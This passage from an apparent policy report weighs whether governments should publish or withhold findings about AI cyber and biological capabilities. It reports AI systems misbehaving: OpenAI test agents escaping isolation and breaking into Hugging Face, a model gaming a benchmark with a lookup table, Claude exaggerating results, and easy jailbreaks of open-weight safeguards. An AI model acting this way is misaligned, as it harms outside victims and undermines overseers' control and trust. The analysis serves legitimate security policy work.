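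Tests of this kind can also overstate models' ability to discover flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), look for them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for what the model had already found. This can happen even without internet access. A model can detect a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it has memorized, but this doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original.

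Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An official who assumes that adversaries lack an exploit because nobody has published one may therefore be badly wrong about k.

### The lag of open-weight models

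An adversary who can't train an advanced AI model can download an open-weight one. The most capable models have been closed, so people can use them only through their developers, who can monitor use and ban customers. Open-weight models with similar abilities have followed some months later. This delay limits how long a finding about a closed model's capabilities stays sensitive. If a government finds in January that a closed model can break into a certain kind of network, and an open-weight model can do the same by July, adversaries can then find the ability themselves and use it without the original developer's safeguards.

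Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months since January. It measured general ability with a single index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. Epoch AI warned that even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

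AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyberattacks. On short tasks that each test a specific skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps, it matched a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

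AISI describes the four-month cyber lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. It warns that its results can't be used to infer anything about other capabilities, or to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. A government should therefore not use this lag to decide when a finding about biological weapons is out of date.

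Other measurements from 2026 fall mostly in the same range:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's general ability level with a closed model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability level with one released four months earlier.
- Lyptus Research timed security professionals on hacking tasks to grade their difficulty and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.
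- CAISI had put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind across several fields in May, as Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reported.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave the newest reading, published by Epoch AI in October, for GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure does not prove that the lag has grown since July. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the choice of tests greatly affects such results. It adds that CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simple, standard set-ups, whereas real users have software built to get more out of the models. AISI thought it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

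An average lag can also hide how suddenly a particular ability arrives. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported on a new Chinese model that was about to become open-weight. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

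Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argued that the ability to build complete exploits had reached an open-weight model within five months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones. Its result is also more alarming than Irregular's, since GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. But Irregular still called this the strongest performance it had recorded for an open-weight model.

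Safeguards did little to slow this down. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. Running the models is also cheap. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress.

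The lag applies best to criminals, who can rent the computers that a large open-weight model needs. An individual who relies on their own computer may have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. The lag may not apply to states at all, because a state could steal a closed model or have its own developer whose best models are unreleased.

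Parts of a finding can stay sensitive after the lag has passed. The lag mostly applies to the fact that a model can do something. A test report may also name an unfixed flaw or describe how the testers drew out the ability, and a new open-weight model doesn't automatically reveal either. Findings on unreleased models stay sensitive for longer, since the lag only starts at release. But a government that spends four months deciding whether to warn defenders about a released model may use up most of their time to prepare.

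### Whether adversaries could use it

Access to a capable model doesn't guarantee success, particularly in laboratory work. Models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure manual skill or whether a beginner can get useful help from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the largest public randomised trial of this question.

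Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. On the main measure, completing the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). The difference was not statistically significant.

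The trial had too few successes to rule out a real effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 times.

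The participants worked between June and August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most beginners competent virologists in a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about what beginners could do with a late-2026 model. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who may gain more because they can already do the manual work.

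Cyberattacks need no manual skill, and the best-known AI-assisted case involves a state. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it called GTG-1002, which it was highly confident worked for the Chinese state. According to the report, the group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. The operators presented the work to the model as defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points.

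Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other firms check it or look for the same intruders, and it gave no public evidence for blaming China. Some suspected the report was marketing, or found it odd that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Anthropic's own report also weakens the more dramatic readings. The group relied mainly on common, freely available hacking tools. Claude often exaggerated its results, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

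If the account is broadly right, AI saved labour for people who already knew how to attack a network. The novices in the laboratory trial lacked the equivalent skill, and AI did not clearly supply it. The two cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but both fit Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of a Goldilocks zone of skill. A state group like GTG-1002 would probably not need a government's test report to learn that such attacks are possible, but it could still learn from the report which methods work and which waste time.

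### Do officials underestimate adversaries?

Critics of secrecy argue that officials habitually underestimate what adversaries know, and Shapiro and Siegel's survey of homeland security officials supports this. The lag before other models match a closed model's abilities also supports it. An official who classified a cyber finding in early 2026 because only one closed model had the ability would have been protecting a fact that anyone could observe by autumn.

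The usual reply is that adversaries may have every piece of the information and still benefit when a government assembles the pieces and confirms that they work. The laboratory trial offers some support for this, since only about 6% of participants completed the main sequence even though all of them could search the internet. The knowledge needed for such work is written down publicly, but a tested protocol could still save a beginner months by warning about each likely mistake. k may be close to 1 for the facts in such a document and close to 0 for the working protocol.

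This reply is getting weaker in cybersecurity, because an attacker can have a model assemble the information and then run the exploit to see whether it works. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. GLM-5.3 fails on most of its attempts at ExploitBench, but an attacker can afford failures at that price. A failed experiment in biology or chemistry can take weeks and use up materials that may attract attention, so a government's confirmation that a method works would help an adversary much more in those fields.

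The critics of secrecy therefore have the stronger case on general findings about cyber capabilities, while its defenders have the stronger case on tested methods in biology and chemistry. The case for keeping unfixed flaws in particular products secret falls somewhere between. An official can partly check an assumption about what adversaries know by giving a few people the current open-weight models and public sources, and seeing how much of a secret document they can reproduce in a month. If they reproduce most of it, skilled adversaries could probably have done so too. Failure is weaker evidence, because a state may have better people and more time.

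## Current threats and how fast defenders can respond

The fixable share, r, includes only the harm that defenders remove before an attacker reaches them. If criminals break into a hospital in the second week, a patch installed in the seventh is too late to prevent that attack. In practice, r therefore depends on how quickly defenders act compared with attackers, and both may learn of a weakness on the same day.

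### Attack times and repair times

Security firms measure attackers' speed as *time-to-exploit*, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. Some firms count from the day the flaw became public instead. The number is negative when attackers strike first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report based on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimated a mean of minus seven days for 2025. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

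The mean of minus seven days may not be typical, because one flaw that spies use for a year before anyone notices can outweigh many that attackers are slow to exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives shares and medians, which such cases distort less. It covers the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026 to a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by Garrity's company, VulnCheck. For 23% of them, there was evidence of an attack on or before the day the flaw entered the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which numbers publicly known flaws. The share was 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

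Rapid7, another security company, reports a far shorter median of 5 days, down from 8.5. It measures the time from a flaw's publication until the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds it to its list of exploited flaws, which is much more selective than VulnCheck's list. Attackers used 61 of Garrity's 495 flaws against computers that VulnCheck had set up as bait, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. The two medians can't be combined, but both are falling.

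Defenders are getting slower at fixing flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, compared with 38% the year before. The median presumably excludes flaws that organisations never finished fixing, so it understates how slow they are. Verizon collected the data before AI-assisted discovery took off, so AI can't explain the slowdown. A likelier cause is workload, since the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier.

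These figures allow a rough estimate of r_public. Suppose that organisations patch at a steady rate and half of them have finished after 43 days. If attacks begin 5 days after publication, about 92% of organisations are still exposed, which would put r_public at roughly 8%. If attacks begin after 80 days, about 28% are still exposed, and r_public would be roughly 72%. In the earlier example with k = 0.2, publication was justified on security grounds only if the public could fix more than 83% of the harm, so it would not be justified in either case. However, the calculation treats every organisation as equally important, and r_public would be higher if those with the most to lose patched first.

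Governments can speed up the repair of software flaws by ordering it. A CISA directive gives federal agencies as little as three days to patch some flaws, such as those attackers are already using. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes a case from the end of October in which attackers had combined three unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that gives staff remote access to their employer's network. The security firm Volexity discovered the attack and told Ivanti, which fixed all three flaws. CISA added two of them to its list on a Friday and gave agencies until Monday to deal with one and until 13 November to deal with the other.

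The attackers were already inside some networks and could evade Ivanti's own tool for detecting tampering, so patching didn't end the danger. Volexity therefore also published signs of the intrusion that other organisations could search for. Once an attack has begun, k is close to 1 for the people behind it, so keeping the flaw secret protects nobody from them. Publishing the signs of intrusion has a different drawback, because it shows the attackers which traces to hide.

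### More flaws than people can fix

AI models now find software flaws much faster than before, as the growth of the CVE catalogue shows. Garrity reports that new entries rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and his other figures imply an increase from about 24,000 to about 35,000. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams forecast 59,000 entries for 2026, and it later raised this to 66,000, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). The count for 2026 had already passed 67,000 by mid-September, and IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year.

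More entries don't mean proportionally more danger. The number of flaws that attackers were known to use rose by only 10% over the same period, to 1.4% of the number of new entries. Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is close to the overall rate, so AI-found flaws don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. But attacks often come months or years after publication, and he warns that it is too early to tell whether they will catch up. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, told a conference in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*).

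In July the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, held a forum for which more than 700 people registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Obvious nonsense had become rarer, but incorrect reports now often looked as professional as correct ones and took as long to check. The volunteers who maintain open-source software were under particular strain. Such backlogs have forced some reporting programmes to close, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

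AI can also help with repair. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. A bank can pay for that work and release new versions of its software often, but a volunteer may have neither the money for the best models nor the time to review what they write. Faster discovery may therefore widen the gap between defenders, and a government that sets r by looking at large companies will overestimate it for everyone else.

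Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much faster flaws can be found than fixed. Anthropic warned that models able to find flaws could help attackers hijack systems or steal data. In May it opened a public ledger of its disclosures and reported that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. According to Garrity, the ledger has stayed at its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings have passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. He could trace only 126 CVE entries to the project, and attackers had used one of those flaws.

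Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overhyped, but the numbers would also fit a large stock of real flaws that nobody has had time to confirm and fix. It matters little who sees the list if most of the findings are duplicates or false alarms, but if most are real, the list would be extremely useful to an attacker and should stay with those who can repair the software. The count of CVE entries can't show which explanation is right, because a software maker can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number. A government could get a better answer by checking a random sample of the findings to see how many are real and still unfixed.

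### Who is told first

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the established way to handle a software flaw, the finder tells the product's maker first and the public later, usually after a fixed time for repair. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency, the maker and the finder try to publish at the same time. Telling the maker first gives it a head start on writing the patch but doesn't shorten the weeks that customers then take to install it. Three newer arrangements try to adapt the process to AI.

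The US government launched the first, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describe how a report moves through it:

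1. Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University.
2. Gold Eagle checks the report, removes duplicates and decides how urgent it is.
3. It sends confirmed findings to software makers, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure.
4. VINCE posts the flaw and a suggested remedy for the public.

Much of this already existed. CISA was using VINCE for its ordinary disclosure process. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) identifies the new parts as joint management by several agencies and the use of advanced AI to sort reports. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should instead restaff CISA and return to the system it had. In August, Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials had explained very little about how the clearinghouse would work, and listed funding, leadership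 and coordination among the challenges.

Gold Eagle is preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk, and a collection of that many unfixed flaws would be worth stealing. The chance of a leak, q, usually applies to one document and one group of recipients, but here a single break-in could reveal everything in the queue. The harm would depend on how many flaws were waiting at the time, so clearing the queue quickly improves security. A government that learns of a flaw before the maker does could also be tempted to keep it secret and use it for spying, a conflict that the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle.

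Companies may also lose some legal protection for sharing information about threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share it, was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies to ask their lawyers whether contracts could replace that protection. If firms hesitate to report threats, Gold Eagle will have less information to pass on, even if it sorts the reports it receives well.

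The second arrangement, set out in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, is a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. A numbering authority is an organisation that may add entries to the CVE catalogue. Many large software makers are authorities for their own products, and an AI company in the trial may not assign numbers to flaws in those products. For other products, a person must confirm the flaw, and the company must tell the maker before the public and propose a fix where it can. The company must also tell makers that they can choose another authority to publish the entry. If no other authority has published it after 72 hours, the AI company may do so.

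This rule prevents an unresponsive maker from blocking an entry indefinitely. But 72 hours is much less than most repairs take, and a volunteer who is contacted on a Friday evening might not read the message until Monday. The trial also requires AI companies to "minimize avoidable zero-day exposure", meaning they should avoid revealing flaws that have no patch. It doesn't specify when exposure counts as avoidable, and each company documents its own disclosure process, including how long makers have to repair a flaw. Two companies could therefore both follow the rules and give makers very different amounts of time. At the end of the trial, the CVE Program will review the results and the burden on others before it decides whether to continue.

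The third is a proposal for reporting what models can do, rather than flaws in particular products. For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and designed a reporting system for abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Whoever finds such an ability, for example a developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator, would report it to a central coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders: the agency responsible for that risk, AI companies, and others who could act, such as firms that make DNA to order. Defenders would get as much time as possible to respond before the public learned of the ability.

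Defenders have time to respond while adversaries either don't know that a model has a dangerous ability or can't get access to such a model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tightens its security and reports the finding, and federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later, a rival country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

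A year is optimistic in 2026, because open-weight models now follow closed ones so closely in cyberattack skills. But an official who learns of the ability during training also has the months left before release, which is the best argument for reporting early.

O'Brien and colleagues leave open which abilities companies should report, and many of their interviewees thought current definitions were too vague. Companies that fear being punished for not reporting something might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, much as AI has overwhelmed the people who check software flaws, while those unsure of legal protection might report nothing.

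| Arrangement | Who hears first | When the public hears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The clearinghouse, then makers and operators | After the clearinghouse has checked the report | Funding, leadership and coordination |
| CVE trial for AI companies | The maker of the product | After the maker; the entry can appear after 72 hours if the maker isn't an authority | How long makers get for repair; whether the trial continues |
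| Disclosure of dual-use capabilities (proposal) | The model's developer and a central coordinator | After defenders have had time to respond | Who coordinates; which abilities count |

### Weaknesses without a complete repair

All of these arrangements borrow from software, where secrecy usually stops mattering much once customers have installed the maker's patch. Weaknesses in a model's safeguards have no such clear end point. A developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, which is faster than waiting for thousands of organisations to install a patch. But the change usually blocks one method or a family of similar methods, and the model keeps the ability that the safeguards were meant to block, so someone may find another way to reach it. So r_limited can rise within days and then stay well below 1.

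A fixed publication date works poorly here because the developer may have blocked the reported method but left a close variant open. It would be safer for the government to retest the model before publishing anything about the method. Meanwhile, it can disclose that the safeguards failed, which customers need to know when deciding how far to trust the product. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't block even the reported method in the copies users already hold.

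Biological threats take the longest to counter, because developing a vaccine or a test takes months or years, and health services then have to make and distribute it. Some defences are quicker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that researchers and companies that make DNA to order could develop better ways to screen orders, since a check for resemblance to known pathogens may miss a new one. But screening helps only if most of these companies take part. In the biological scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, an improvement makes a freely available tool meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, and the government tracks progress and develops countermeasures gradually.

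When defenders need a long time to develop a fix, the case for restricted sharing depends on how soon an attack is likely. In the example with k = 0.2, sharing beat withholding only if the recipients could fix more than 29% of the harm. Scientists who need three years to develop a countermeasure may fix none of it in the first year, so sharing the details with them brings little protection if adversaries are likely to act within months. If the danger is several years away, the same scientists should get the details as soon as possible, because they can't start work without them. A policy for biological information therefore needs an estimate of both when an attack becomes likely and how much of the harm defenders could eventually fix.

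### The Hugging Face breach

Within days, an incident can change who needs information. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, running in a test of hacking skills, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published its account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR and Redwood, two outside organisations that had investigated the incident, published reports the same day.

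At first, the people who most urgently needed information were Hugging Face's security staff and the developers who relied on the site. They needed to know what the intruders had reached, and it mattered little to them whether the intruders were people or machines. OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents, but it did not identify them as its own until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. This suggests that the victim of an unexplained automated attack should immediately send its technical traces to the main AI developers, since one of them may be able to match the traces to its records and switch the attacker off. Under the usual rule of first telling the maker of the flawed product, the warning would not have reached OpenAI, because OpenAI did not make the software under attack.

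After 20 July, other developers needed to hear about a different weakness, the failure to contain the agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Any company or government running similar tests could have used even a short warning to check its isolation. Waiting for a full investigation would have left such tests exposed for more than five weeks, while an early public account of how the agents got out might have helped someone repeat the attack. A two-sentence private warning to the few organisations that run such tests would have largely avoided both risks. The public could wait longer for the technical details, but it had a strong claim to learn quickly that a company's test had harmed an outsider.

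## How rising model capability changes what is safe to share

A government's estimates for a document can go out of date when a developer releases a stronger model. More people can then use what the document describes, which raises D, the possible harm. Adversaries can more easily infer what the government omitted, which raises k. But defenders can also find and repair weaknesses faster, which raises r, and they have more reason to listen to a public warning. Whether the government should share more or less depends on which of these changes is largest.

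### Skills, repairs and warnings

A model can make dangerous knowledge easier to use without adding anything to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model helping someone choose a biological software tool, run it and interpret the output. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. However, writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and a randomised trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from using a model in the laboratory.

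SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with PhD biologists on some of the steps needed to assemble viral DNA. The models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. If this pattern holds more widely, a government that writes out a dangerous procedure in full turns it into the kind of task that models do well.

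Defenders benefit from the same progress. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. Stronger models also make public warnings more valuable, because organisations may be relying on assumptions that no longer hold. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the companion post to AISI's Zero Energy result, warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the agency advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

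An organisation can act on that warning without knowing how the models got into the simulated network, but it may not act fast enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency's advice includes dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch a flaw fully.

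### Rebuilding what the publisher left out

Governments often publish a summary and withhold the details, which protects little if a reader's AI model can fill them in. In *ReproBAIT*, a study for AISI and SecureBio, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this on three AI tools that biologists and chemists use to design proteins and molecules. They asked four coding agents to rebuild each tool's main function. In each run, an agent had suitable training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. Some runs also provided the abstract of the paper describing the tool, and others provided the whole paper. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one measure.

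| Tool | Best score from the abstract | Best score from the full paper | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source molecular design tool | 102% | 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 103% | 113% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, the most complex | 58% | 60% | $31.24 |

Scores above 100% don't mean that the agents built better tools, since the agents optimised for the only measure that was scored. The RFdiffusion3 scores exclude attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored around 100% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not count any attempt on that tool as a clear success. But for the other two tools, giving agents only the abstract instead of the paper made little difference. The average ProteinMPNN score was 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the paper. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 97.7% in its best attempt.

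The agents may have remembered some of the answers. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, which is old and widely copied, but in only 3 of 24 on the closed-source tool. Three tools are also too few to support a general rule. The agents didn't have to find the training data, which may be the hardest part for someone building a harmful tool. A publisher may therefore gain more by withholding sensitive data than by withholding code.

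These results weaken one form of restricted sharing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes giving people access according to the risk of a tool and their own verified legitimacy. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people get around such safeguards by modifying or building tools themselves. A government planning to publish a redacted document could first give it to a current coding agent and see how much of the removed material the agent reconstructs.

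### How results and methods age

A test score usually becomes less sensitive as stronger models appear. Suppose that in February 2026 a government had kept secret the new Claude Opus 4.6's score on AISI's short cyber tasks, because criminals might use it to choose a model. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could do much more. By July, AISI had found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on those tasks, so anyone able to run it could observe the ability. If k for this fact rose from 0.3 in February to 0.9 in July, the best choice in the earlier example changes from restricted sharing to publication. The old score also has a new use, because AISI needs results from superseded models to measure how fast abilities are growing.

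The opposite can happen with a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Suppose a model must succeed at all 32 steps of an attack, and a secret method halves its chance of failing at each step. Its chance of completing the attack is its chance of success at one step, raised to the power of 32.

| Model's success rate per step | Completes the attack without the method | Completes it with the method | Gain in percentage points |
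|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 80% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3 |
| Next model, 90% | 3.4% | 19.4% | 16 |
| Much later model, 99% | 72.5% | 85.2% | 13 |

An official who tested the method on the older model might have judged it almost harmless, but with the next model, the same instructions let an attacker succeed about one time in five. The instructions add less again once a model hardly needs them. Real steps aren't independent and a model can retry, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

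There is some evidence for both parts of this pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so simply letting a model work for longer achieves more with a new model than with an old one. Scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and helps it divide up a task, seem to be further along in the pattern. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a set of software tasks by almost 40%, and that new models in a basic set-up did not match the previous generation's best agent. The advantage has since narrowed. In a small ProteinMPNN comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that a more elaborate scaffold changed the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by at most 1.6 points.

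Methods for defeating safeguards can also lose value because developers improve the safeguards. For some kinds of request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, though it found weaknesses in every system it tested. A jailbreak that still works on a stronger model is more dangerous than before, so a government should test an old method on the newest models before releasing the method.

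### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours.

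When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. Using METR's results file, Poleg estimates a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The choice of period greatly affects forecasts, because a horizon grows almost fourfold in a year if it doubles every 188 days and about sevenfold at 129 days.

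In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

AISI's *cyber time horizon* applies the same idea to short, self-contained hacking tasks. AISI now focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the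 start of a faster trend.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and simulates a small company with weak defenses whose network the attacker has already entered. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later got stronger results from a newer version of the same model, so capability can jump without the release of a new model.

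| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget reports. A government that had planned its disclosures around AISI's forecast would have been unprepared.

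Each measure helps with a different part of a disclosure decision.

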